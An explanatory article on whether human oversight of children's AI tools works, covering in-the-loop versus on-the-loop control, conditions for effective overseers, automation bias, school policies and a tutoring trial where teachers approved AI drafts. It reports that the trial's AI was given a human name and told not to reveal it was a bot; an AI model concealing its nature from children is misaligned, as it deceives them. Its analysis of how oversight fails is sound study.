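# Human oversight of AI tools used by children: whether it works and what it requires

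## What human oversight of a child's AI tool consists of

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the supervision of an AI system by a person who can normally influence how the system runs or what results from it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) use roughly this definition in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* and take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. When the user is a child, the overseer (the person who should watch the tool and step in) may be a parent, a teacher, a tutor or a reviewer at the company that runs the tool. Schools, governments and companies often promise such supervision with the phrase "a human in the loop", which covers very different arrangements, including some in which the adult can do almost nothing.

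Suppose a school has told parents that an adult oversees its AI tutor. At eight in the evening, a 13-year-old doing algebra homework asks the tutor how to begin solving 3(x − 4) = 18. The tutor replies that the first step is to multiply out the bracket, and that this gives 3x − 4 = 18. The 3 should also multiply the 4, so the correct line is 3x − 12 = 18, and x is 10. The pupil has no reason to doubt the reply and arrives at 22/3.

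The school's statement is true, in the everyday sense, of arrangements that differ in what the adult sees, when the adult sees it, and what the adult can change. A human tutor at the company might read each reply before the pupil does and be able to rewrite it. A teacher might have a live list of conversations and be able to interrupt any of them, but only if the teacher is at the screen when pupils are working, which may be eight in the evening. A teacher might instead read the week's conversation logs on Friday, after the homework is in. Or the only adult might be the head of mathematics, who chose the AI tutor's settings in September and has never read a conversation. A parent may see only that the app was open for forty minutes.

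### How many children use AI, and which tools

Like this pupil, 86% of children aged 9 to 17 in the United States use AI in some form, and 24% use it daily, according to *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 children by Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children's media. The 86% includes children who have only seen the AI summaries above search results. The share who use chatbots is 67%, rising from 58% at ages 9 to 12 to 71% at 13 to 15 and 77% at 16 and 17.

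A second survey from the same organisation gives lower figures for the youngest. In Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), 36% of 9-year-olds, 55% of 11-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds had used an AI chatbot or companion. That survey seems to have asked only about use in free time, which would explain the gap. Either way, a great many users are below 13, the official minimum age for the most popular chatbots.

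Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, reports in *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026) that 56% of 8- to 17-year-olds in the UK use AI. Across Europe, around seven in ten 9- to 16-year-olds do. Many of those children never decided to start, according to LSE's *New report underlines how AI is already a major part of childhood* (2026), because AI was added to search engines, messaging services and social media they already used. An adult who checks a child's phone for AI apps would miss the AI built into these services.

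Schoolwork is one of the main things children use AI for. In PISA 2025, the OECD's international test and questionnaire for 15-year-olds, 46% of students in OECD countries said they use AI chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. *Students are using AI in school and test scores are down* (Hong, 2026) reports from the same study that 86% had used chatbots for at least one kind of schoolwork. About one student in five does so almost daily, according to the OECD's *Student school life and beyond*.

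Personal uses are harder to count because the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. Common Sense Media found that among US children who use AI, 37% had discussed feelings or personal problems with it and 57% had asked about their health or body. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) found that 12% of all US teenagers aged 13 to 17, including those who don't use AI, had used it for "emotional support or advice", compared with 54% for schoolwork. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* found that 72% of US teenagers had tried an AI companion, a chatbot that plays a friend, a partner or a character. Jacqueline Nesi, a researcher cited in Spark and Stitch Institute's *New Data Reveals How and Why Teens Are Turning to AI Companions*, thinks that number may be slightly too high because some teenagers may have counted any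 chatbot as a companion.

The kinds of tool differ in what they give an adult to oversee:

- An AI tutor helps with exercises, usually through a school account, so the school can often read the conversation.
- A general chatbot, such as ChatGPT, answers questions on almost anything. A child can use some of these without an account, and then there is no account for a parent to supervise.
- A companion chatbot offers company rather than help with a task. Some toys have one inside, and then the conversation is speech and an adult in the next room may hear half of it.
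- A grader proposes marks or comments on a pupil's work. The pupil may never touch it.
- Monitoring software scans what pupils write or search for and alerts an adult to signs of danger.

An adult uses AI grading or monitoring software, but its mistakes affect the child.

### In the loop and on the loop

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, suggest replacing the image of a loop with the causal question of whether the system would still produce its output if the person did nothing. If it would not, the person is in the loop and acts as a "gate", because the output requires a human act. If the output goes ahead by default but the person can stop, change or override it, the person is on the loop and acts as a "switch".

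The company tutor who must press "send" before the pupil sees anything is a gate, while the teacher with the live list is a switch. The two can look nearly identical on a screen. Suppose each draft reply appears with a ten-second countdown. If the reply goes out only when the adult clicks "approve", the adult is in the loop; if it goes out unless the adult clicks "stop", the adult is on the loop. On an older and influential scale of automation, the move from approval to veto is one more step towards machine authority, but Baum and Laux regard it as a change in kind. If the phone rings and the adult looks away, the pupil has to wait when approval is required, but otherwise receives 3x − 4 = 18 unchecked.

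One person can hold both positions. A teacher may have to approve every grade an AI proposes (in the loop) and also be free to change the AI's marking instructions when they work badly (on the loop).

A person on the loop can oversee an AI tool in real time or afterwards. In real-time oversight, the adult watches the system as it runs and can change the reply in question. In oversight afterwards, the adult reads logs or samples and can change only what the system does next. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed university tutors who reviewed students' past conversations with a learning assistant, and they classify this as oversight afterwards. Oversight counts as real-time if the output has not yet taken effect, however many hours have passed. Suppose an AI proposes grades on Friday and the school's system publishes them on Monday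 unless the teacher changes them. On Baum and Laux's account, a teacher who reviews the grades on Sunday is still exercising real-time oversight, with a delay.

A teacher who reads the algebra log on Friday has missed that chance, but can still report the fault to the company and explain the bracket to the pupil. The explanation repairs the damage without changing the system, and for a school it may be the correction that matters. This works because a misunderstanding about brackets can wait until Friday, whereas a message about self-harm needs a faster response.

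An adult can also oversee the tutor before a conversation starts, by setting which topics it may discuss, at what hours, and whether it may give final answers. The adult then judges whether the range of possible replies is narrow enough, rather than judging any particular reply. Baum and Laux count this as being on the loop only if somebody can see how the limits work in practice and revise them. A choice that nobody can revisit is ordinary product design. The September settings therefore qualify if the head of mathematics reviews them, though it is hard to think of a setting that would have prevented the bracket mistake.

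### When an approval step supplies no oversight

A gate is less safe than it looks, because it requires an adult to act before anything reaches the child but doesn't require the adult to check what the tool wrote. Suppose the company tutor is handling a dozen pupils at once, nearly all the drafts are fine, and the mistaken line 3x − 4 = 18 looks like any other line of algebra. The tutor clicks "approve". The pupil gets the same mistake a few seconds later, and the tutor's approval gives the pupil and the parents more reason to trust it.

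Faas and colleagues write that an approval step which people pass routinely "supplies no oversight at all". Baum and Laux likewise define an overseer as someone who has prepared systematically for the role, can consciously monitor and intervene, and can thereby substantially reduce the risks. On their account, this is always an on-the-loop role. A tutor who reads each draft carefully and rewrites the bad ones oversees the AI because they have the power to correct it, and requiring them to click to approve each message adds nothing to that oversight. This is partly a choice of definition, but it is useful because a school can easily confuse an adult's approval of a message with evidence that the adult checked it. How often the two coincide in practice has to be measured, and a later section describes a trial in which human tutors approved an AI tutor's messages one by one.

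### Four conditions for effective oversight

An overseer therefore needs more than the right position. Sterz and colleagues, who work in computer science, philosophy, psychology and law, argue that an overseer is effective if and only if they know the situation, have the power to change it, can keep paying attention and act, and are motivated to do so.

Knowledge (their term is "epistemic access") means knowing enough to recognise a risk and to know what would avert it. It does not have to be perfect. In the algebra case, the adult has to know how brackets work and see the reply itself, because a summary such as "worked on linear equations, 40 minutes" does not show the error. Many parents do not even know that their teenager uses chatbots. McClain and colleagues found that 64% of US teenagers said they use them, while about half of parents said their teenager did. Nor do children reliably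 tell adults about problems. Common Sense Media found that, among those who said a chatbot had shown or told them something unsuitable, 33% had told a trusted adult about the latest occasion.

An overseer with the power to change the outcome ("causal power") may be able to act on the system or only on its effects. The company tutor can rewrite the reply, and the Friday teacher can still correct the pupil's misunderstanding. A parent with a time limit can end the session, but that doesn't correct what the pupil was told. Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to make a difference, such as a stop button that does not work. A "report this answer" link is a pseudo-option if nobody at the company opens the reports.

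The third condition, which they call "self-control", is that the person can choose a course of action and carry it through, which includes staying attentive. Their example is somebody who monitors a fleet of self-driving vehicles. So little happens that a normal person's mind wanders, and the oversight then fails even though the person is willing and well informed. A teacher who spends the evening checking mostly correct algebra is doing similar work, after already teaching all day.

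Motivation ("fitting intentions") means that the overseer wants to reduce the risk, with due regard to other people's interests. Overseers who lack it rarely bear ill will. More often, they have another goal that conflicts with oversight. For example, a teacher who adopted the AI tutor to save time loses some of that time with every conversation they read closely. Rules meant to strengthen accountability can also backfire. If the company tutor has to file a report after rewriting a reply, letting a doubtful one through is easier than rewriting it.

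All four are matters of degree, and how much is enough depends on the risk. The Friday teacher may be effective enough for errors in algebra but quite ineffective for a child in distress on a Tuesday night. Sterz and colleagues also hold that knowledge, power and self-control together make a person morally responsible for the outcome. If so, when a school names a teacher as overseer but doesn't let them see the conversations, the teacher takes the blame for outcomes they aren't morally responsible for.

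### How checking goes wrong

An adult who formally meets the conditions may still defer to the AI tool. This tendency to favour an automated output over other evidence, including one's own judgement, is called automation bias. For example, a teacher who watched a pupil draft an essay in class may still doubt the pupil because an AI-writing detector (software that estimates how likely it is that AI wrote a text) gives the essay a high score. Sterz and colleagues note that the bias is most likely with systems that work well, because people can then reasonably turn their attention elsewhere. As an AI tutor improves and makes fewer mistakes, the adult may become less likely to notice the ones that remain.

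Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is following an automated output that is wrong. For example, an AI grader gives 4 out of 10 to a correct proof because the method is unusual, and the teacher enters the 4. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. A school counsellor who reads only the messages that monitoring software flags will miss a pupil who writes about self-harm in slang the software does not recognise. Omission errors are harder to guard against because the adult has no output to question.

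Anchoring means staying too close to the first number or answer one sees. For example, a teacher who would have given an essay 70 sees the AI's 55 and settles on 60. The teacher has overruled the AI, but seeing its grade still lowered the mark by ten points. A later section covers experiments on how far teachers defer to AI grades.

Over-reliance is accepting AI advice that is wrong, as the company tutor does by approving 3x − 4 = 18. Under-reliance is rejecting AI advice that is right, as when a teacher, after a week of false alarms, dismisses an alert about a pupil who really is in danger. A warning to distrust the tool may reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. Counting how often adults override an AI is therefore a poor way to judge their oversight without also knowing how often the AI was wrong.

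## Why adult supervision is held to be necessary, and who disagrees

Official guidance on AI in schools usually calls for an adult to stay in charge, even though adults make all the checking errors just described. The case for this is that children's judgement is still developing, adults know the child and the setting, nobody can delegate a duty of care to software, and learning depends on relationships. These premises support supervising AI tools, but they also support other conclusions.

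### What the official documents ask for

An early official version of the argument is the U.S. Department of Education's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Teaching and Learning* (2023). The first of its seven recommendations was to make "humans in the loop" a key criterion for using AI in schools. *Teachers Must Be Central to Unlocking How AI Can Improve Learning* (Klein, 2023) quotes officials describing a future "more like an electric bike and less like robot vacuums". A rider still steers an electric bike, while a robot vacuum can run unattended. *The Department of Education Shouldn't Treat Human in the Loop as a Silver Bullet* (Diebold, 2023) objects that the department was wrong to want human oversight of every application. The objection has some force, since a spelling checker and a program that proposes suspending students hardly need the same supervision.

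The report was non-binding advice from an administration that has since left office. The Keystone's *More than half the states have issued AI guidance for schools*, written before Pennsylvania had any guidance, reports that there were no federal rules and that at least 28 states had their own frameworks. Some states have since gone beyond advice. A 2025 Arkansas law requires school districts to adopt AI policies under which an authorised human employee makes any final decision, according to the Education Commission of the States' *Artificial Intelligence Guidelines* (2026).

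The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Implementing AI in Schools* says schools "should always require a human review" of "all items generated by an AI tool", especially in grading, placement and discipline. The state's *AI in K-12 Education* adds that AI must not be the only grader.

UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, focuses on governments and companies rather than on supervision by parents and teachers. The third version of its *Guidance on AI and children* (2025) sets ten requirements for governments and companies, beginning with regulation and oversight and going on to safety, privacy and fairness. None of the ten headings calls for a parent or teacher to watch a child's conversations. UNICEF also signed the *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and the Rights of the Child* (2025), published by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The statement says "Human oversight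 is indispensable", but the passage is about online platforms that detect bullying, grooming and harmful content, so the overseers are presumably the platforms' staff.

### How far each premise reaches

"Children are not small adults" is the first principle in UNICEF's *Child Centric AI*, because their thinking and emotions change quickly as they grow. An eight-year-old may mistake a chatbot's friendliness for friendship and its confident tone for knowledge. Somebody should notice when this happens, but the nearest adult may not. UNICEF's *Snapshot of AI Usage and Concerns Among Children and Parents* (2026) reports a survey of about 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17, and 1,000 parents or caregivers, in each of ten countries, including Brazil, Pakistan and Serbia. On average, 15% of the children were concerned about AI giving them bad advice, compared with 18% of the adults. Worry is a poor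 measure of judgement, but these results suggest the adults were barely more wary than the children.

The premise that adults know the child is more promising. A teacher may know that a pupil's father died last month and that an exercise on life expectancy can wait, while the software has only what somebody typed into it. This knowledge is the main thing an adult adds to a well-made product, and the study described next shows adults using some of it.

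A duty of care needs somebody who can answer for what happens to the child, and software can't, because nobody can dismiss it, sue it or shame it. The school keeping this duty doesn't mean that staff must inspect each output, although people often infer that it does. A school answers for the safety of its lunches by choosing the supplier, inspecting the kitchen and acting on complaints, without asking a teacher to taste every meal. It could meet its duty over an AI tutor in much the same way, if it had good evidence about the tutor.

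The premise about relationships has wide support. Ballotpedia's *AI guidance issued by state departments of education* records that California's education department considers human relationships crucial in education. In Edutopia, an education magazine, an English teacher argues that pupils put up with the labour of writing partly because they know a person will read the result. This is a good reason for adults to teach and to read pupils' work themselves, but a weaker reason for them to supervise software that teaches, since a teacher can read chat logs without talking to any pupils. New York City's school authorities start from much the same premise and conclude that younger pupils should not use the software at all.

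### What seven mathematics teachers caught

Walkington, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Should there be a teacher in-the-loop?*, followed seven middle school mathematics teachers in six US schools who together taught 521 pupils. The teachers had ChatGPT rewrite word problems from their curriculum, on percentages, proportions and equations, around things their pupils liked. They were in the loop in the strict sense, because they corrected ChatGPT's versions before setting them as classwork or homework.

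EdSurge's *Why a Teacher in the Loop Isn't Optional in the Classroom*, from December 2026, introduces the study with a chatbot that suggests Minecraft, a game built almost entirely of square blocks, for a lesson on circles. The corrections that Walkington and colleagues print are mostly less comic. For 143 problems the teachers wrote 558 prompts, of which 415 were follow-ups to ChatGPT's first attempt. The researchers sorted the follow-ups into overlapping categories, including these:

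| What the teacher wanted changed | Follow-up prompts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unrealistic numbers or quantities | 92 | A character had half a coin |
| A setting pupils wouldn't recognise | 64 | Seventh-graders were shopping for curtain rods |
| Wording that was hard to read | 27 | The problem was too wordy |
| Mathematical difficulty or clarity | 16 | The original's decimals had disappeared |
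| Inappropriate or biased content | 9 | The problem featured an influencer with a bad press |

One teacher noticed that ChatGPT had turned a problem about a plane into one about a car without changing the speed, and asked, "Can we make the driver obey the speed limit?" Another scenario tracked a person's weight, a topic that a teacher of 12-year-olds has reason to avoid. The teachers had some knowledge of the world and of their class, which is needed to catch such problems.

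The teachers' knowledge of youth culture had gaps, though, and they sometimes relied on the tool they were checking. When they wanted a specific game, brand or celebrity in a problem, they named it in 105 follow-up prompts and left the choice to ChatGPT in 99. Aniefuna reports in *What Happens When AI Suggests Minecraft for a Lesson on Circles?* that they also asked it whether children still eat Takis, a brand of crisps. The pupils rated the problems about 2.5 out of 5 for interest on average, and many wanted references closer to their own tastes. In a related study, *Mathematics Teachers Interactions with a Multi-Agent System for Personalized Problem Generation* (2026), one pupil objected to the whole idea, saying "I don't want to like math, this feels awful." Another proposed that pupils enter their interests themselves.

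The study is good evidence that teachers can catch mistakes, but not of how reliably they do, because Walkington and colleagues did not count the mistakes teachers missed. Some evidently got through. When the researchers asked pupils whether anything in a problem was wrong, 13 answers pointed to the setting and 5 to the numbers, though some of these were matters of taste. The teachers were also paid volunteers with two hours of training, and they usually worked in front of two researchers who asked them to explain themselves, conditions in which few people are careless. Walkington and colleagues write that putting a teacher in the loop "does not automatically ensure" that the teacher will monitor anything.

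Creating one alternative version of a problem took about four minutes, so a ten-problem assignment took forty. The researchers had hoped to create four versions of each problem but abandoned that as untenable. Walkington told EdSurge that adapting the output had not become less work in three years, even with training.

### From "ought to" to "can"

Suppose that all four premises are true. They show that adults ought to supervise, and it remains open whether they can.

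Pennsylvania's advice that a person review everything an AI tool generates is demanding but possible for a set of word problems that a whole class will share. It is much harder to follow with an AI tutor. If 25 pupils each receive 20 replies during one piece of homework, the teacher has 500 replies to read. At ten seconds each, that takes 83 minutes, and a teacher with five such classes would need nearly seven hours. Before chatbots were common, the Christensen Institute, a think tank that writes about education, made a similar point about teaching. It said that most teachers know how to discuss an essay with each pupil but have too many pupils to do it often.

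Parents have fewer children to watch, but many of them know less about the tools. In UNICEF's interviews in ten countries, 38% of the children and 12% of the parents or caregivers had used AI. Both figures have probably risen since the interviews ended in early 2025. A UNICEF presentation from January 2026 calls parents "critical but under-supported", which is fair because they have a duty to supervise but little means of doing so.

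A defender of supervision can reply that a duty doesn't lapse because it is hard. If a school can't supervise a tool, it should hire more staff, choose a tool with fewer or simpler outputs, or go without one. This reply is sound, but it concedes a lot, because few schools can hire someone to read chat logs. That leaves a product that needs less watching or no product at all, and each option has its advocates.

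### Products that are safe with nobody watching

In July 2026 dozens of organisations, including Amnesty International, signed 5Rights Foundation's *The inaugural Global Dialogue on AI Governance must deliver for children* (2026). They write that parents and children "should not be expected to bear the burden of managing risks" that companies have built into AI systems. The signatories argue that before selling a system, a company should have to show that it is safe and respects children's rights, and have this independently confirmed. They would ban chatbots that imitate people, and other manipulative designs, until their makers can meet that standard.

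The strongest reason for this view is that children mostly use AI when no adult is present. An adult who is asleep, at work or unaware that the child has the app can't protect the child, but a safeguard built into the product works at any hour. It also works for every child, whereas protection that depends on parents is best in homes where the parents have time and know the technology. UNICEF found that in nine of the ten countries it studied, more educated parents were more likely to have used AI. The company can also correct a fault for all children, while a parent who spots it can correct it for only one.

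UNICEF tends toward the same view. It wants guardrails set to their highest level by default, and in *When AI becomes a friend* (2026) it asks regulators to prevent harm rather than react to it. It still sees a role for parents and educators.

It is hard to know that a product is safe. A chatbot's replies depend on what the child types, so nobody can test them all before release, and a reply that is harmless to most children may harm one. For example, advice on cutting calories could harm a child with an eating disorder the company knows nothing about. A safe product can also teach badly. A tutor that wrongly expands 3(x − 4) to 3x − 4 could pass any reasonable safety test. The signatories seem to accept that adults will still have work to do, since they also ask for resources and support for teachers and parents. Their view is more persuasive as a claim about who should carry the main burden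 than as a claim that supervision could stop.

### Keeping younger children away from it

New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest school districts in the United States, announced bans on pupils' use of generative AI in September 2026. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, published in Education Week that month, reports that Los Angeles chose a moratorium for all pupils. New York City Public Schools forbids software with "student-facing" generative AI in classes for two-year-olds up to grade 8, when pupils are 13 or 14. The district says that generative AI "can interfere with human interaction and hands-on learning" at those ages. High school pupils may use it in limited, guided ways, and all of them must complete two 45-minute lessons on how AI works and what it is suitable for.

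A school that can't supervise a tool, and can't wait for proof that it is safe, can decline to use it. A head teacher can enforce that decision more easily than a rule about the quality of supervision, because it is much simpler to find out whether a class uses a chatbot than whether a teacher reads the logs attentively. A district that has been too cautious can lift a moratorium later, and a child who first uses an AI tutor at 14 may have lost very little. It is harder to make up several years of a child's schooling if the district adopted the tool too soon.

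New York's ban covers only the AI that pupils use themselves, so a teacher could presumably still use it as Walkington's seven did and hand out the corrected problems. The ban also doesn't apply at home. Most American children already use AI in some form, and those who can't use a school's tutor, with its logs and limits, may use a general chatbot that has neither. Age limits on the products themselves would also apply outside school, but according to a UN brief described in CADE's *UN calls for stronger safeguards for children*, age restrictions and age checks alone are unlikely to protect children adequately and may create new risks to their privacy.

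UNICEF's survey bears on this as well. Children whose parents restricted what they did online were less likely to have used AI. UNICEF regards this as a cost of too much restriction, because those children miss the chance to develop digital skills. Someone who wants to keep children away from AI could cite the same result as evidence that restriction works. The survey can't settle even that much, since strict parents may differ from other parents in many ways. (The evidence on parental controls has a section of its own.)

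### Privacy and growing independence

A third group of objections is that constant supervision might harm older children. The *Joint Statement* describes children as gradually becoming able to exercise their rights independently of adults. It calls for any restriction on a child's freedom of expression and information to be "lawful, necessary and proportionate", and for confidential ways for children to report problems. The 5Rights signatories want governments to end unlawful digital surveillance of children, including in schools.

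A 16-year-old may want to ask an AI tool about contraception, whether she might be gay, or what would happen if she reported her stepfather. If she knows that a parent or teacher reads her conversations, she may not ask at all, or she may ask somewhere that nobody supervises and that lacks the first tool's safeguards. In UNICEF's survey, 11% of the children who used AI had sought advice from it about things that worried them, so this is not a rare use. Pupils will also have to judge AI outputs alone at 18, and it is hard to see how they will learn to do so if an adult has always done it for them.

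Companies already try to satisfy both sides. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, for users aged 13 to 17, on 18 August 2026. Weldon's *A Principal and a Student Reviewed the New ChatGPT for Teens* reports that the product's guiding principles include a commitment to "treat teens like teens" and that it gives parents more oversight. These aims are compatible if parents see little of their child's ordinary use and more in an emergency, but somebody has to decide what counts as an emergency.

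That decision is the weak point of the case for privacy, because the privacy that lets a teenager ask about contraception can also hide a plan to hurt herself. The *Joint Statement* also argues from rights and does not measure the harm that supervision does. But hardly anyone wants a seven-year-old to have confidential conversations with a chatbot, or a parent to read everything a 17-year-old writes. The disagreement is probably about the years from 11 to 15 and about which subjects an adult may look into.

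### Where the disagreement is about facts

The opposing sides share more values than their documents suggest. Much of what divides them is factual:

- **How much of a child's AI use an adult can see.** If it is only a small part, supervision can't be the main protection, however conscientious the adult is.
- **How often adults who do look catch the errors that matter.** The study of the seven mathematics teachers leaves this open.
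- **Whether a test before release predicts what happens in real conversations.** The case for products that need no supervisor depends on it.
- **Where children go when a school removes a tool.** A ban looks much better if they do something else than if they open another chatbot at home.
- **What older children stop asking when they know an adult can read it,** and whether close supervision delays their own judgement or trains it.

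Some of the disagreement would remain even if the facts were settled. Two parents might agree that reading their daughter's chats has a one in a hundred chance of revealing something serious, and that she would be hurt if she found out, but still disagree about whether to read them.

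## An adult approves each message before the child sees it

An adult who must approve every message has more control over what a child reads than any other overseer of an AI tool. Such approval is one of the few kinds of oversight researchers have tried in real classrooms. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a randomised trial in five UK secondary schools in May and June 2025. The trial involved 17 expert tutors, all qualified teachers, and 165 pupils aged 13 to 15. Eedi is a British company that runs a mathematics platform for schools, and LearnLM is a version of Google's Gemini model with extra training for teaching.

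### From a wrong answer to a reply

The pupils answered multiple-choice questions on Eedi's platform during their normal mathematics lessons. Suppose a pupil has to find the value of 2r² − 4r when r is −2. The answer is 16, because 2 × 4 is 8 and subtracting −8 adds another 8. If the pupil picks one of the three wrong options, the platform already has a likely explanation, because Eedi has matched each one to a common misconception.

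An alert goes to a team of online tutors, and one of them opens a chat with the pupil. The platform randomly assigns the tutor either to write the messages or to supervise LearnLM. If the tutor is supervising, the platform sends LearnLM the question, the pupil's answer, the likely misconception and a page of instructions. The instructions are to use short Socratic questions that lead the pupil to find the mistake, and not to give the answer.

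LearnLM's draft then appears on the tutor's screen. The tutor can approve, edit or replace it, and is supposed to keep revising until they would be happy to send the message as their own. One draft from the trial that would suit this question read "Still not quite there. Think carefully about subtracting a negative." The tutor deleted an emoji and sent the rest. The pupil answers, LearnLM drafts another message, and after about eight turns the pupil tries the question again.

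The pupil's screen looked the same whether or not LearnLM was involved. Pupils knew from the consent process that their tutors might use AI, but LearnLM's instructions gave it a human name and told it not to reveal that it was a bot. One sample reply to rude pupils included "please remember you are speaking to a real person!" Hiding the difference made the comparison fairer, but it left only the tutor knowing which messages an AI had drafted, so pupils could not take extra care with those.

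### What the tutors changed

LearnLM produced 3,617 drafts, and the tutors approved 2,691 of them (74.4%) without any edit. Including drafts in which they changed only one or two characters raises the share to 76.4%. Nearly all of those tiny edits concerned an emoji, but one corrected the highest common factor of 6 and 9 from 2 to 3, so even a tiny edit can be important.

The tutors edited or rewrote the remaining 926 drafts. The most common reason, in 44.3% of cases, was pacing. Typically the pupil had found the right answer and wanted to move on, but LearnLM had drafted another question. One tutor imitated such a pupil: "No, I've got it. I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?" In 33.6% of cases the tutors made the message clearer or fitted it better to the question, and in 19.5% they adjusted its tone. One tutor liked to greet pupils she had helped before, which LearnLM could not do because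 it had no information about earlier sessions.

Most of this work is teaching rather than protecting children from harm. It supports the argument that adults contribute their knowledge of the child, since a tutor can tell from a few curt replies that a pupil is about to give up.

The 74.4% approval rate doesn't show how carefully the tutors read, because it could come from careful tutors with a good model or hurried tutors with a mediocre one. Their edits show that they were reading much of the time, but their trust in the AI also grew. Their average comfort with AI tools rose from 3.4 to 3.9 out of 5, and one tutor said she became "disappointed" when she had a session without its suggestions. The LearnLM Team give a single approval rate for the whole trial, so we can't tell whether it also rose over the seven weeks.

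### How the pupils did

The researchers compared the two kinds of tutoring with each other and with short pre-written hints. The percentages below are their estimates, adjusted for how well each pupil did before the trial.

| What the pupil got right | Written hint | Human tutor alone | LearnLM with a tutor approving |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same question, on a second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
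| Any later question in the same unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| The first question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Pupils were much more likely to correct a mistake after either kind of tutoring than after a hint. The only sizeable gap between the two kinds was on the next topic, where pupils who had chatted with LearnLM did 5.5 percentage points better than pupils who had a human tutor. The 95% credible interval for that gap runs from −1.4 to +12.4 points, which means the researchers' statistical model gives a 95% probability that the true value is in that range. Supervised AI might be a little worse than a human tutor or a good deal better. The researchers put the probability that it is better at 93.6%.

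Eedi announced that AI tutoring with a human in the loop "outperforms" human tutoring, a stronger claim than that interval supports. It was more careful in *Launched*, where it introduced a larger trial and called the earlier findings "signposts, not conclusions".

The advantage did not reappear in that larger trial, which Eedi ran with Google DeepMind in ten UK schools from April to July 2026. Each of the 1,179 pupils had the same kind of help throughout. The 74's *5 things you should know about new AI tutor study* (2026) reports that pupils with any form of tutoring, human or supervised AI, answered 56% to 58% of similar follow-up questions correctly, compared with 43% for pupils given Eedi's standard material.

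The researchers also gave the pupils Star Maths, a standardised test, before and after the ten weeks. Among the 916 who took it both times, neither kind of tutoring raised scores above those of pupils given the standard videos and practice questions. Tutoring seemed to help girls and may have set boys back. Pupils used the platform for only about half an hour a week, which was perhaps too little to affect scores on a broad test. Still, the lack of an overall gain is relevant to parents who hear that an approved AI tutor is as good as a human one.

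### What the approval itself added

None of these figures measures the effect of the tutor's approval. To measure it, the researchers would have had to compare pupils who received LearnLM's drafts directly with pupils whose tutors checked every draft first. The 2025 trial had no group that received unchecked drafts, and neither did the 2026 trial, which Brazão (2026) registered as *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics*. The 2026 trial had two AI groups, both supervised by experts, that differed only in how much information about the pupil the AI received.

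Having tutors approve each message could have reduced what pupils learned. Bibi Groot, Eedi's chief impact officer, discussed the first trial on Mr Barton Maths Podcast's *Building an AI tutor with Google DeepMind*. The show notes suggest that the AI did better on the next topic because it kept asking pupils to think about their reasoning, whereas human tutors who were short of time tended to diagnose the mistake and fix it. If so, the tutors' most frequent edit, cutting the questions short, removed some of what made the AI effective. But the edits may equally have helped, because the tutors reported that frustrated pupils lost interest in the question altogether, and pupils who have stopped reading can't learn from it.

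The study may also have understated the difference between the two kinds of tutoring. The same tutors supervised LearnLM and taught pupils directly on the same days. Three of the five tutors the researchers interviewed said they had learned something about teaching from LearnLM's drafts, and they may have used these ideas in their own chats.

Trials in which nobody approves the AI's messages give only indirect evidence about whether approval is needed. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutors with human tutors for the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school, and found equivalent gains. In *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), a trial with 1,763 pupils in Sierra Leone, teachers included Google's chatbot in mathematics lessons for eight weeks, and attainment rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation. So an AI tutor can teach without an adult approving each message. But these averages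 are a poor measure of safety, because an approval step exists largely to stop the occasional bad message, and one bad message in several hundred would hardly change an average score.

### Five errors, or at least five

The LearnLM Team reports finding no harmful content in the drafts and only five factual errors (0.1% of drafts). One error was in the highest common factor of 6 and 9, and another was a stray word in Chinese characters. In the other three, LearnLM got the exercise or the pupil's answer wrong, for example by telling a pupil who had chosen "impossible" that the choice was "certain".

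The 0.1% figure counts only errors that tutors caught. The team describe an audit of all 3,617 drafts, but their account of the methods shows that they searched for errors only among the 926 drafts that tutors had changed. Tutors had corrected all five mistakes before pupils saw them. Any error that a tutor overlooked would be among the 2,691 drafts approved without an edit, which the team included in the total but did not check again. There may have been no such errors, since the tutors were experienced and the mathematics was not hard for them, but this method would have found the same five errors even if the tutors had missed another fifty. The finding of no harmful content has the same weakness.

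The platform logged every draft, so a second tutor could check all the approved ones. At 15 seconds each, this would take about 11 hours.

Tutors caught five factual errors in 3,617 messages. The podcast's show notes describe these messages as "3,000+ conversations", which makes the error rate look lower. At about eight turns a session, the messages came from roughly 450 conversations, so tutors caught a factual error in about one conversation in 90.

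### Why people miss rare errors

Five errors in 3,617 drafts is about one in 720. A tutor who checked a draft every 15 seconds without a break would see one error every three hours on average.

The best evidence on how well people spot rare targets comes from studies of searching images rather than reading text. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that radiologists and airport security staff are susceptible despite their training, and that attempts to reduce the effect have often failed.

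The known errors in LearnLM's drafts were much rarer than 1%, at 0.14%. That is close to the incidence of breast cancer in Australia, which *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* gives as 0.115%. Detection may be even worse at such rates. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analysed millions of searches in a smartphone game about airport scanning and found that players' detection of the rarest items was "disturbingly poor".

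Habit is part of the explanation. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes how people who repeatedly report finding nothing begin to give that response faster, sometimes before they have found a target that is present. Adults who repeatedly click "approve" could easily develop the same habit. A tutor can take as long as necessary to check a draft, as a radiologist can with an X-ray, but a tutor with three other pupils waiting has a reason to hurry.

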